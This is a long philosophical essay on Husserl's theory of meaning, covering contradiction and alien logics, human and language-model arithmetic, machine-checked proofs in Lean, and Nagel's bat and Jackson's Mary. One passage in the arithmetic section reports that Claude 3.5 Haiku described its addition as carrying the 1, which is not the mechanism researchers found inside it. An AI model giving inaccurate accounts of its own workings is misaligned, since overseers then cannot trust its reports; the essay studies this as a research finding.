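Suppose a being that speaks something very like English accepts both "It is raining" and "It is not raining". We should first check that both sentences are about the same place and time, and that "raining" means the same in each. When people in a faint drizzle say that it is and isn't raining, they aren't contradicting themselves. They mean that a little water is falling, but not enough to count as proper rain.

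If that isn't the explanation, we can look at how the being uses "not" on other occasions. Perhaps it accepts "It is not raining" in every kind of weather, and likewise accepts the "not" version of any other sentence. Then its "not" rules nothing out and might add no meaning to a sentence, so we would have no reason to translate it as our "not".

Perhaps, though, the being uses "not" as we do. It says "There is not any milk" when the jug is empty, and goes out to buy some. It believes that it is raining because it has looked out of the window, and that it is not raining because it read a forecast this morning, but it has never put the two beliefs together. The philosopher F. A. Lange, whom Husserl quotes at length, noticed that people accept gross contradictions as long as they keep the parts separate. When we point out the conflict, the being stops believing the forecast. It had a false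 belief about the weather, but its logic is the same as ours.

The difficult case is a being that keeps both beliefs after we have pointed out the conflict, and insists that it means what we mean. We should ask what else it is now willing to accept, because in standard logic a contradiction implies every statement whatever:

1. It is raining.
2. So either it is raining or the moon is made of cheese.
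3. It is not raining.
4. So the moon is made of cheese.

The same steps would prove any sentence we put in place of the one about the moon. If the being follows them, it has to accept every sentence, and we learn nothing from its accepting any particular one. It would then be much like Conant's cows. To accept both sentences about the rain but not the one about the moon, it has to reject a step, most naturally step 4. It would then deny that we can always rule out an alternative because its negation is true.

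### Whether the being has changed the subject

In *Philosophy of Logic* (1970), the American philosopher W. V. Quine holds that once someone accepts a statement together with its negation, whatever she is using for "not" no longer expresses negation. She believes she is denying a law of logic, but she has only changed the subject. Quine doesn't rule out good reasons for adopting another logic, but he thinks she would be replacing our notion of negation with a different one, not discovering that ours breaks the law. Donald Davidson later used related ideas to argue against the possibility of untranslatable conceptual schemes.

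This is the right verdict on the being that puts "not" into everything, but it is less convincing for the being in the difficult case, whose "not" almost always behaves like ours. We don't usually conclude that someone means something different by a word because she disagrees with us about one strange case. Quine can reply that the law of contradiction is so central to the meaning of "not" that no exception is possible, but the being disputes that the law is that central.

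Graham Priest, a contemporary logician, is a real example. He holds that some contradictions are true, and one of his main reasons is the sentence "This sentence is false". If it is true, then it is false, because that is what it says. If it is false, then what it says is correct, so it is true. Many logicians respond by restricting what counts as a meaningful statement or by revising the rules for the word "true", but Priest accepts that the sentence is both true and false.

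He can do this without accepting everything else. Like other logicians, he holds that "not A" is true when A is false, and false when A is true. Standard logic adds that no statement is both true and false, but Priest drops this rule. Let A be a statement that is both, and let B be the false statement that the moon is made of cheese. Then "A or B" is true, because A is true. "Not A" is also true, because A is false. But B is not true. So the reasoning in step 4 can lead from true premises to an untrue conclusion, and accepting the contradiction doesn't commit Priest to B. In his logic, "not both A and not A" is still true for every statement A, although for some statements it is also false.

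A follower of Quine will say that "not A" means something that is true only when A isn't, so no statement could be true together with its negation, and Priest must mean something else by "not". Priest would answer that this assumes our ordinary word works as standard logic says it does, when sentences like the one above are evidence that it doesn't. The two sides offer each other reasons for different answers to a real question about negation, so it would be odd to say they are talking about different things. At least some people who depart from standard logic therefore disagree with the rest of us, and Quine's reply doesn't work in general.

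But Priest isn't much like an alien. He accepts most of the inferences other logicians accept and thinks true contradictions are rare. He has argued that there are none in the part of the world we can observe, so he would tell the being that it is wrong about the rain.

Husserl holds both that truth is the same for every judge and that the law of contradiction is part of what "true" means. Priest questions the law, but he isn't a relativist. If he is right about his sentence, it is both true and false for every judge, including angels. So even if Husserl is wrong about this law, Erdmann's view gains no support.

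### How much logic two thinkers have to share

Priest and his critics can argue because they both reject some statements and treat accepting one statement as a reason for or against accepting others. If the being in the rain did neither, we could not tell whether it was making judgments or only noises. Disagreement therefore seems to require some shared logic, though not necessarily any particular law. One thinker might give up the law of contradiction and another a different law, provided each kept enough of the rest.

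This argument may show only what we need to recognise thought in others. An inscription that nobody can read may still be writing, and aliens may reason in ways we could never identify as reasoning. This is a good objection to any claimed proof that every mind shares some logic with us. But we take the inscription for writing because its signs repeat and combine as they do in scripts we can read. If the aliens' behaviour had nothing in common with anything we call reasoning, it would be unclear what we meant by saying that they reasoned. At most, a shared minimum of logic may be necessary for reasoning.

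The argument against shared objects requires a mind that lacks some structure needed to grasp an object we can grasp. Husserl's angels are not such minds, because they can reach the same truths as we do by unfamiliar methods. A being whose logic differs from ours only in part can still judge that it is raining, and we can tell it when it is wrong. If a being shares no logic with us, we have no reason to say that there is a truth it fails to grasp, because we have no reason yet to say that it is trying to grasp one.

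## Numbers grasped by insight, by symbols and by a neural network

Husserl's mathematical angels would reach our theorems by methods we never use. Human beings also grasp numbers in more than one way. We can tell just by looking that there are three cups on a table, but not that a stadium holds 40,000 people. Husserl's first book, the *Philosophy of Arithmetic* (1891), deals with this difference. In a 1913 draft quoted in *Husserl's Psychology of Arithmetic* (2012), he traced all his later studies back to his early work on arithmetic and mathematics.

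### Three dots and 1,729

If there are three dots on a page, you can pick out each one, hold them together in thought and notice how many there are. Husserl calls this a proper presentation of the number. Fukao (2026), in *Authentic and Inauthentic Number Representations in Husserl's Philosophy of Arithmetic*, explains that it depends on collecting, the activity of combining separate things into a group. The things don't need to have anything else in common. One of Husserl's examples is a group made up of a feeling, an angel, the moon and Italy.

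Nobody can do this with 1,729 dots. Husserl put the limit at about twelve, though the exact figure didn't matter much to him. Beyond the limit we present numbers symbolically, through signs that each pick out exactly one number. He compares a house we are looking at with a house we know only from a description that fits it alone. The numeral 1,729 likewise describes a single number, the one made up of one thousand, seven hundreds, two tens and nine ones.

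How quickly someone names a number doesn't show which kind of presentation they have of it. Domino players can name ten or twelve dots at a glance. Husserl says they have learned to connect the look of the pattern with a number word, and denies that they have collected and counted the dots. A player could therefore be right every time without having counted, even though we would naturally assume she had.

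Husserl thought we would have no use for arithmetic if we could properly present every number. He calls arithmetic "a sum of technical means for overcoming the essential imperfections of our intellect". For example, we have to calculate to find out that 1,729 is the sum of two cubes in two different ways, as 12³ + 1³ and as 10³ + 9³. A mind with all numbers properly present would see this as easily as we see that 2 + 3 = 5.

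Would that mind be thinking of the same number we are? Husserl says only that a proper presentation and the matching symbolic one are logically equivalent, meaning they apply to exactly the same objects. Fukao finds this unclear but points out that arithmetic depends on it. If the two presentations had different objects, our calculations with numerals wouldn't be about the numbers we count.

Husserl gave a fuller answer in the *Logical Investigations*, using the number (5³)⁴. We can expand this to 5³ × 5³ × 5³ × 5³, then replace each 5³ with 5 × 5 × 5, each 5 with 4 + 1, and so on until only ones are left. He says that sum of ones would be the number itself. It would contain 244,140,625 ones, so nobody will ever take it in all at once, but the definitions still determine which number we mean.

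This poses a difficulty for the dependence claim, which requires that the number could in principle be present to whoever thinks of it. Either the claim is false, or "in principle" means that we ignore the limits of human attention. If we ignore our own limits, we need a reason not to ignore those of other minds.

A defender of the claim might reply that with a better memory we would do to large groups what we already do to small ones, whereas a machine that has never collected anything would need a new ability. This reply seems fair. It places the difference between us and the machine in how we grasp small numbers, though it doesn't show that the machine can't think about numbers.

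### Calculating without insight

Husserl returned to symbols in §9 of *The Crisis of European Sciences* (1936), and by then they worried him. Algebra lets a person reach correct results in geometry by moving letters and signs according to rules, much as in cards or chess. He compared science to a machine that anyone can learn to operate without understanding why it works.

Husserl thought technical calculation was legitimate and necessary, but he complained that people who only calculate may forget what the calculations were originally about. *Intuitive Finitude and Symbolic Infinitude in Husserl's Philosophy of Arithmetic and Crisis* finds both attitudes throughout his work. He valued technical calculation because it makes up for human limits, but deplored the blindness it had brought.

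A schoolgirl who divides ¾ by ⅛ shows what he had in mind. She turns the second fraction upside down, multiplies, and gets 6. She may not realize that she has found how many eighths there are in three quarters, but her answer is still correct and still about fractions. She lacks insight into something she is already calculating about, and she could gain it in five minutes if we cut up a cake and showed her.

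### Addition as rotation

Language models can also add, although they are trained mainly to predict the next piece of text. Kantamneni and Tegmark examined how three models do this in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

Inside such a model, each piece of text becomes a long list of values called activations, which the model's layers change step by step. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that one part of the activations for a number rises roughly in line with the number's size, while other parts repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. We can draw each repeating part as a position on a circle, and a circle combined with a steady rise makes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by turning,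 much as a clock's hand turns from nine to two in five hours.

Take 27 + 48 on the circle with period 10. Ten steps make a full turn, so each step is 36 degrees.

1. 27 goes round twice and stops 7 steps further on, at 7 × 36 = 252 degrees.
2. 48 goes round four times and stops 8 steps further on, at 8 × 36 = 288 degrees.
3. Together they make 540 degrees, which is one full turn and 180 degrees more.
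4. 180 degrees is 5 steps, so the answer ends in 5.

On this circle, 65, 75 and 85 all fall at the same point. On the circle with period 100, each step is only 3.6 degrees, so 27 is at 97.2 degrees and 48 is at 172.8. They add up to 270 degrees, which is 75 steps. In theory that is enough to identify the answer, but the steps are so small that an error of 7 degrees would give 73 or 77. The other circle corrects such an error because it shows that the last digit is 5, and 75 is the only nearby number that ends in 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark conjecture that models use circles for this accuracy, and compare it to our preference for digits over slide rules.

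The activations represent a position on a circle by its cosine and sine, and a formula taught in school combines two such positions: cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*. For 252 and 288 degrees this gives (−0.309 × 0.309) − (−0.951 × −0.951), which is −1, the cosine of 180 degrees. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the models use a formula like this but could not isolate the step.

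A pattern in the activations might play no part in the addition, so the researchers also tested its effect by changing the activations. They recorded GPT-J's activations for the first number in one sum, inserted them while the model was working on a sum with a different first number, and measured how much this raised the model's score for the answer to the sum they came from. They then repeated the test, inserting only the activations the helix predicted. Averaged over 100 pairs of sums, at the layer where each worked best, the real activations raised the score by 8.34 and the helix by 7.21, compared with 3.09 for a polynomial curve fitted as an alternative. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. Deleting the helix from the activations hurt performance about as much as deleting the activations altogether.

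This is strong evidence that GPT-J uses the helix when it adds. Researchers could also trace the helices for the two numbers through GPT-J to the end of the sum, where layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the answer and later layers turn it into a numeral. The evidence that all three models add this way is weaker, because the helix for the answer had less influence in Llama. On some other tasks, such as dividing by 5 and dropping the remainder, the helix also did worse than a general statistical summary of the activations.

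The models add differently from us, but their method relies on symbols that people invented. The periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 suit base-ten notation, which the models learned from human writing. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in models trained from scratch on addition alone, how numbers are split into pieces of text can determine whether circles form. A model that must produce a long answer in several pieces has to work out remainders after division by 1,000, and this leads to circles. If each number is a single piece, circles may or may not appear, depending on the training method.

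### How a model added 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The researchers found two parallel paths, one that estimated the answer at around 92 and another that used the 6 and the 9 to determine that it ended in 5. Combining the two results gives 95.

To test this, they reversed the activity of the components for a number ending in 6, and the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. Doing the same for the 9 produced 91, which has no equally neat explanation, and the researchers warn against reading much into such figures.

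A further test shows that these components aren't used only for written sums. One that responds to adding a 6 and a 9 was also active just before the year in a reference to volume 36 of a scientific journal. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this component with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

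They also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. That method is correct, but it isn't the one the researchers had found the model using. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to learn to add without such help.

Husserl's domino player could make the same mistake if she told us that she had counted the dots. None of us can report what happens in our brains when we recall that 6 + 9 = 15. It is misleading to compare the helix with carrying the 1, because a person carries the 1 knowingly, while the helix is more like the workings of neurons. Carrying the 1 is closer to what a model does when it writes out the steps of a long sum and then uses them. So the unfamiliar mechanism doesn't show that the model's answers are about unfamiliar objects.

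### Addition and quaddition

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) takes up an older doubt, from the philosopher Saul Kripke, about whether someone who gets sums right is really adding. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Your past answers all fit addition, but they also fit a rule Kripke calls "quus", which agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Kripke asks what makes it true that you meant plus, so that your answer to 68 + 57 should be 125 rather than 5. Your past answers can't make it true, because they fit both rules.

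Barman and colleagues think neural networks give a practical reason to take the doubt seriously. In their experiments, models were nearly perfect on sums of the length they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. The researchers tried six remedies from earlier research. Many extended the range of lengths the models could handle, some considerably, but accuracy still collapsed eventually. The rule for adding doesn't change when the numbers get longer, so the researchers would expect a system that had learned it to get worse gradually.

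The philosophical argument doesn't distinguish networks from people, since Kripke meant it to apply to people, who have each done only finitely many sums. Barman and colleagues explain that Kripke's own solution relies on a community correcting its members, and reply that a model taking a test has no such community around it. That is true during the test, but people do correct models at other times, and a person working alone is still adding.

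The collapse is better evidence, though it could have another cause. A network might have learned to add and still put digits in the wrong place. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, cites earlier work that attributed many errors in long additions to noise that pushes a carry over the boundary between two digits. If this is right, those errors are failed attempts at addition, whereas a system following quus would answer 5 every time, even without noise.

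### What a check in Lean certifies

We already know the right answers to sums. Proofs of new theorems are a harder case, because perhaps no person has the insight that the machine might lack.

Lean is a programming language in which people, and now AI systems, can write a theorem and its proof. A computer then checks that every step follows from the definitions, the assumptions and earlier results. An author can leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry", so one of the first things to check is whether any gaps remain. When OpenAI published solutions to ten long-standing problems in August 2026, the Lean versions contained no such gaps, according to Quartz (2026).

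A successful check shows that the theorem, as written in Lean, follows from the assumptions and definitions supplied. This demanding test catches slips that human referees miss, but it doesn't show that the formal statement means what we think it means. For instance, subtraction on the natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so Lean will accept a proof that 3 − 5 = 0. A reader who doesn't know this convention will think that Lean has proved something absurd. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* makes the related point that mathematicians still have to judge a proof's assumptions and its importance.

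This is close to the game with signs that Husserl described in the *Crisis*, except that a computer now enforces the rules.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results, which the company selected after giving the model about 4,000 problems, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. An outside panel of mathematicians advised on the release but did not endorse the results. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to OpenAI's repository, cited in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

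The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one of them and affected the other two. It also revised 14 more. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that its own audit found it. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

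Other readers had trouble following the manuscripts. A mathematician writing in ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior colleague looked up the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. The colleague said that, as a journal editor, he would have put it in the bin.

When a machine proof is hard to follow, bad writing seems the likelier explanation until someone shows that the ideas themselves are beyond us, like the functions of Husserl's angels, which would take a human being a thousand years to understand. Human authors also write badly. Machine proofs don't have to be obscure, either. The company Axiom told Axios that it aims to publish each machine proof in Lean together with a version people can read (*AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*, 2026).

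### Whether a correct proof grasps the theorem

A correct proof doesn't by itself show that whatever produced it understood anything. A program that listed every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and submitted each one to Lean would eventually find a proof of any theorem that can be proved there. We wouldn't credit it with insight, because it would treat the proof the same way as the gibberish before it.

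OpenAI's model can't be searching blindly. Its average result took computing power equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and a blind search would need vastly more. The model must somehow favour promising steps. We can't tell from the finished proof whether this is insight, but other behaviour might show it. Someone who understands a proof can usually say where it uses a given assumption and what goes wrong without it. A system that could do this reliably for new theorems would have much of what we look for in a mathematician, whether or not we decide it has thoughts.

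Understanding a theorem is also different from having a proof of it. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. People understood this for more than three centuries before Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, and most of those who understand it today couldn't follow his proof. So it is possible to think about what a proof establishes without having insight into the proof. The program that lists strings would have a proof but no understanding of the theorem.

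Suppose a mathematician believes a theorem only because the proof checker Lean has accepted a proof she can't follow. In *Husserl's Phenomenological Theory of Intuition*, Kidd distinguishes what Husserl calls evidence, which comes from having the thing itself before us, from the justification a belief gets from other beliefs. On this distinction, the mathematician has justification without evidence, because she infers that the theorem is true from the checker's reliability. Her thought is still about that theorem, even though it is empty, without the fulfilment that following the proof would bring.

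In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Their proof used a computer to check well over a thousand cases, far too many for a reader to take in. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the proof meant letting something like an experiment into mathematics. One can reply that long proofs by hand also depend on trusting memory, notes and colleagues, so the difference may be one of degree.

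The same is true of ordinary arithmetic. We can confirm with a calculator that 1,729 × 1,729 = 2,989,441, but nobody has the kind of insight into that equation that we have into 2 + 3 = 5. If grasping a truth required such insight, people would grasp very little arithmetic, a conclusion Husserl never drew.

A person with a calculator can still lay out three rows of three dots and see why 3 × 3 = 9. A network trained on text has never collected any dots, and Husserl holds that symbolic numbers presuppose properly presented ones. But Fukao notes that Husserl doesn't restrict this requirement to a single individual, and that someone might learn the numeral 9 before collecting nine things. If it is enough that other people have counted, a network that learned its numerals from their writing could meet the requirement, but if each thinker must have counted something herself, the network fails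 it however good its proofs are. Husserl's text leaves both readings open. The second reading would need an argument that what a community knows about small numbers can't reach a new member through language alone.

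## A bat's experience and the human attempt to think about it

Husserl's givenness claim is that an object's kind determines how it can be present to a thinker. The claim is strongest when the object is an experience, because an experience always belongs to somebody and seems to be present in person only to whoever has it. Numbers, by contrast, don't belong to anyone, so a person and a machine can at least try to grasp the same one.

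### Why nobody else can have your headache

Husserl argues for this in §50 of *Cartesian Meditations*, which grew out of lectures he gave in Paris in 1929. If your headache were directly accessible to me, as my own headaches are, it would be part of my conscious life and therefore one of my headaches. If everything in your mind were accessible to me in this way, Husserl concludes, "ultimately he himself and I myself would be the same".

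If surgeons ran a cable between our brains so that I felt a pain whenever you stubbed your toe, Husserl could say that there were two pains and that mine had an unusual cause. Someone else might say that there was one pain with two owners. Either way, I would feel the pain as mine, so I still wouldn't have reached a pain that is yours alone. Extra sensors don't help here, although they seemed to help the conscious fog perceive every side of a table.

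Husserl contrasts another person's experience with the back of a physical thing. I can walk round a table to see its back, but I can never feel your headache as you do. In §52 he explains that I rely instead on the consistency of your behaviour. If you wince, dim the lights and ask for an aspirin, each action fits the others and supports my belief that your head hurts. If your behaviour stopped being consistent, I might suspect that you were a "pseudo-organism", something that only looks like a living body. He compares this with memory. We can't return to our past and can only check one recollection against another, but we can still think about it.

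No creature can have another's experiences, even within the same species. Your identical twin can't have your headache any more than a bat can, and one bat can't have another bat's experiences. If being unable to have an experience prevented us from thinking about it, nobody could think about anyone else's experiences.

Husserl says in §53 that I take another person to see things as I would see them from where he is. That works well for two people on opposite sides of a table, because changing places makes up for the difference in position. But a bat also differs from me in how it perceives, so if I climbed into the attic and hung upside down next to it, I would only find out how the attic appears to a human being hanging upside down.

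### Nagel's argument

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel made this second difference famous in *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974). He chose bats because few people doubt that they, as mammals, have experiences, yet most of them perceive mainly by sonar. They send out rapid high-pitched cries and detect the echoes.

1. A creature has conscious experience if and only if there is something it is like to be that creature.
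2. What an experience is like belongs to a type of viewpoint, and only someone who can take up a viewpoint of that type, at least in imagination, can fully conceive it.
3. Our imagination works with material from our own experience, and we have no reason to think that sonar is like anything in that material.
4. So we can form only a schematic conception of what a bat's sonar experience is like.
5. Physical descriptions become more objective by depending less on any particular viewpoint.
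6. So a more objective physical description of the bat takes us further from what its experience is like.

The word "type" in step 2 separates Nagel's point from Husserl's. Nagel says explicitly that he isn't talking about the privacy of experience. One person can often know what another's experience is like, because both can occupy the same type of viewpoint. This is harder the less the other creature is like us.

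The argument that makes the bat's experience hard for us to grasp also explains, in step 5, why the difficulty doesn't spread to everything else. Nagel imagines a Martian scientist who has no sight but understands lightning as a physical phenomenon. The Martian will never understand how lightning looks to us, but lightning is more than its look, so the Martian and we can each set aside our own way of perceiving it and still think about the same thing. We can't do this with the bat's experience, because how sonar is for the bat is what we were asking about.

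Nagel thinks that experiences may be physical, and that we may even have evidence that they are, but that we don't yet understand how they could be. Similarly, someone who has never heard of metamorphosis might lock a caterpillar in a sterile safe and find a butterfly there weeks later. She would have good reason to believe that the butterfly was once the caterpillar, without any idea how that could be.

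Step 3 is less secure than it looks, as Nagel partly admits in a footnote. Some blind people detect nearby objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane. If we knew what that was like, we might roughly imagine what it is like to have the bat's more refined sonar. Nagel replies that someone who takes up the bat's viewpoint only roughly will have only a rough conception of its experience. This seems right, but it makes the barrier between species a matter of degree.

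### Believing in what we can't imagine

Suppose intelligent Martians tried to work out what it is like to be human and failed. They would be wrong to conclude that it isn't like anything in particular, because we know from our own experience that it is. Nagel thinks we would make the same mistake if we failed to work out what it is like to be a bat and concluded that its experience has no specific character. In the preface to a 2024 reissue of *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, he says we could be confident that what we didn't know about the bat was real.

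In Husserl's terms, we intend the bat's experience emptily, but a thought can have an object even if the thinker can't picture it. Someone who wonders what it is like for that bat to hear an echo from that moth is thinking about a particular experience, provided the bat has one, because she picks it out by its owner and its cause. Her thought is emptier than that of the man looking for his inkpot, since he knows roughly what finding it will look like and she has no idea what having the bat's experience would be like.

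This is a problem for the dependence claim, which says that we can mean an object emptily only if it could in principle be present to us. A defender could weaken the claim to say that we can think about an experience only if we could have one of the same type. I could then think about your headache but not about a bat's sonar experience. Nagel couldn't accept this revision, though his talk of types may seem to invite it, so it would need support from elsewhere. He believes that bats have experiences of a type we can't have, and he couldn't believe this without thinking about those experiences.

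### Akins and the wingflapper

All of this assumes that there is something it is like for a bat to use its sonar, which the philosopher Kathleen Akins doubts. In *What is it Like to Be Boring and Myopic?* (1993), she reviews the neuroscience of echolocation and argues, against Nagel, that objective study can bring us closer to a creature's viewpoint or show that the creature has none.

It can do this partly by finding what Akins calls negative constraints. For example, if a monkey's eyes don't respond to infrared light, we know something about what its visual experience lacks. She thinks a bat's sonar probably doesn't give it an inner picture of the objects around it. She imagines a "wingflapper", a tiny pilot inside the bat who reads dials that show how far away a target is, in which direction it lies and whether it is worth eating. The dials stand for areas of the bat's auditory cortex.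 So little has to happen between reading the dials and moving the wings that a fairly simple control system could replace the pilot. For example, a large looming shape might just trigger a sharp upward turn. Akins infers that the bat may have no experience of a world of objects, and so perhaps no point of view at all.

If she is right, "what it is like for the bat to echolocate" refers to nothing, just as "phlogiston" does. Our confidence that the bat has such an experience therefore depends partly on facts about bats.

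*Strong Neurophilosophy and the Matter of Bat Consciousness* replies that the fuller evidence shows that bats are more than bundles of reflexes and short loops from input to output. It also notes that Akins is more cautious than some of her admirers and presents her reading as reasonable rather than conclusive.

Her argument has a further weakness, which no finding about bats would remove. Even if sonar doesn't present objects to the bat, there may still be something it is like to use it. Someone who feels dizzy with her eyes shut needn't be perceiving any object, but there is certainly something it is like to be dizzy. A bat that learned only "near, left, edible" from its sonar might have a very sparse experience. We would find this harder to imagine than an experience of objects in space, because it would be less like seeing.

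Akins shows that Nagel's schematic conception of bat experience can be wrong. Nagel describes bat sonar as three-dimensional perception that allows distinctions comparable to those of vision, but Akins uses evidence from the bat's brain to question that comparison. So physiology can correct our ideas about an experience we can't imagine, even if it can't give us that experience.

### Mary and the ability to imagine red

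In 1982 the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson described a scientist called Mary who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. From books and a black-and-white television she has learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson argued that since she already knew all the physical facts, some facts are not physical. He later gave up this conclusion, but philosophers still discuss the case.

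Mary could have the experience she lacks more easily than we could have a bat's, because she has human eyes and a human brain and only needs to leave the room. But until she leaves, she is like us in knowing a great deal about an experience she has never had.

David Lewis thought that Mary gains abilities when she leaves the room, not knowledge of a further fact. In *What Experience Teaches*, Lewis (1988) says that knowing what an experience is like means being able to remember, imagine and recognise it. He was building on a proposal by Laurence Nemirow, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis* notes. Mary would then be like someone who has read everything about cycling and finally gets on a bicycle. If Lewis is right, what we lack is an ability to imagine the bat's experience, so there need be no fact about the bat that we cannot know.

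One objection to Lewis uses people with blindsight, who have damage to the visual parts of the brain. They can often say correctly what is in front of them while insisting that they see nothing, so they seem able to recognise things without knowing what it is like to see them. But they recognise shapes in the world, and Lewis means the ability to recognise an experience when we have it.

A case in Andrew Lee's *Knowing What It's Like* is more difficult for Lewis. Ms. Scarlet, who has also lived in black and white, spends five minutes a day in a room with 100 labelled colour chips, each a different shade of red. In tests after the first visit, she confuses scarlet with vermilion and crimson. A hundred days later she almost never does. Lee concludes that she at first knew only approximately what it was like to see scarlet and came to know it exactly. Lewis could agree, because abilities also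 improve with practice. But in the first minute, as Ms. Scarlet stares at the scarlet chip, she doesn't yet have the ability to recognise that shade or call it to mind later. It would still be odd to say that she doesn't know what it is like to see it while she is looking at it.

Mary also gains something that doesn't look like an ability. Looking at the tomato, she can wonder whether it looks like *this* to her sister. Her guess will be true or false, and she couldn't have made it in the room. Lewis's account seems to leave this out, though Schwarz, in *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not*, warns against reading Lewis as denying that knowing what it is like involves any knowledge of facts. Schwarz explains that Lewis is using "information" in a special sense when he says that Mary gains none.

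Mary may have gained a new thought without learning a new fact. Perhaps she could already think about the experience of red as the state that ripe tomatoes cause in people, and having the experience gave her a second meaning for it, just as "the victor at Jena" and "the vanquished at Waterloo" are two meanings that refer to Napoleon. If so, we can think about the bat's experience too, but we lack the way of thinking about it that bats would have if they reflected on their experiences. Nagel would want to know how two such different meanings could refer to the same thing. We can follow Napoleon from Jena to Waterloo, but nobody can yet trace a similar connection between a brain state and an experience.

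### Concepts that require the experience

A phenomenal concept is one that lets us think about what an experience is like. Several philosophers, including Michael Tye and David Papineau, have held that only someone who has had an experience, or one relevantly like it, can have a phenomenal concept of it. This view might seem to give the revised dependence claim the support it needs.

The requirement is too strong if taken strictly. In a postscript to *Mad Pain and Martian Pain*, Lewis sets out an opponent's case about Vegemite, a yeast spread. The opponent says that if you haven't tasted it, you don't know what it is like and never will until you do. But Lewis adds an exception for cases where something else produces the experience, or "counterfeit traces" of it, in you. With the right false memory, you would know what Vegemite tastes like without having tasted it. Lee mentions a similar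 case, in which an exact copy of you has just come into existence. The copy has no past, yet it seems to know what pain is like as well as you do.

These cases don't help us much with the bat, since they involve brains already in the state that human experience would have left them in. Lee's main argument applies more widely. He thinks phenomenal concepts differ in how many possibilities they rule out, and that we can have very imprecise ones for experiences we have never had. Professor Gray, who studies colour but sees only in shades of grey, tries to imagine scarlet. Lee thinks this allows Gray to tell that seeing scarlet is more like seeing grey than like hearing a trumpet. So Gray knows something about what seeing scarlet is like, though less than a colleague with normal sight.

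Gray's conclusion may not depend on his imagination, since an equally expert colleague without eyes could reach it from what other people say about colour. Lee thinks Gray would still have the better grasp. Gray may well, but the fact about similarity doesn't show it, because they both know that fact.

The least precise concept on Lee's scale captures only that there is something it is like to have the experience. Lee thinks we can have at least this concept of any experience, including a bat's. Someone may object that it is too thin to be called a phenomenal concept. Lee says that we could reserve the term for more precise concepts, but that any cut-off would be arbitrary.

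Whoever is right about the name, Lee's remarks on reference undermine the revised dependence claim. He says he isn't sure that he thinks of the look of scarlet any differently from the look of vermilion, yet he can still think about each separately. So something other than his idea of what the experience is like must determine which one he means, perhaps a description, a causal connection or the usage of people who know the colours better. If we need such help to think about our own colour experiences, we should allow it to someone thinking about a bat's experience. Perhaps only bats can have a precise phenomenal concept of sonar experience, but it doesn't follow that only bats can think about that experience.

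### Describing an experience by its structure

Nagel ends his essay by proposing to improve on such thin concepts with an objective phenomenology, which would describe experiences, at least in part, in terms that creatures incapable of having them could understand. We might use it to explain something of sight to a person born blind, or of sonar to ourselves. He doesn't think comparisons such as "Red is like the sound of a trumpet" will help much, and he puts more hope in the structural features of perception.

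Lee has developed this idea, using "structure" to mean what a formal model can capture, such as how many ways an experience can vary or how similar one experience is to another. Suppose a creature has three sensations, each exactly as different from the other two. If we placed them along a line so that distance stood for difference, the two at the ends would be too far apart. We would need a flat surface, where they could form a triangle with equal sides. So the sensations must vary in at least two ways, and we have learned this without knowing what any of them is like. Human colour experiences vary in three ways: hue, saturation and brightness. If we found out that an alien's sensations varied in seven, we would know something definite about experiences we couldn't imagine.

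Lee argues that anyone with any experience could in principle understand such facts, because they involve only the general concept of experience and structural concepts such as number, part and distance. A creature could form the general concept from whatever experiences it has. We can understand a structure without having experiences that share it, since mathematicians work with spaces of a trillion dimensions.

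Lee agrees that structure doesn't tell us everything. If the alien had another set of sensations arranged exactly like our colours, we still couldn't tell whether they were colours or something we have no name for. Comparing seeing scarlet to hearing a trumpet's blare is of limited use for the same reason. *Toward an objective phenomenological vocabulary (2013)* draws on the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce to argue that the two experiences share a structure. But even if they do, someone who knew the trumpet's sound and the shared structure would not know which features of the sound to leave out when thinking of the colour.

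Bîclea, in *The Difficulties of Developing an Objective Phenomenology*, objects that nobody can grasp the felt qualities of an experience without sharing the viewpoint of whoever has it. That limits what objective phenomenology can deliver, but Nagel had said from the start that it wouldn't capture everything. Akins (1993), in *A bat without qualities?*, discusses the similar intuition that science might reveal the shape of an experience but must leave out its tone. She thinks we can't tell in advance what science will reveal.

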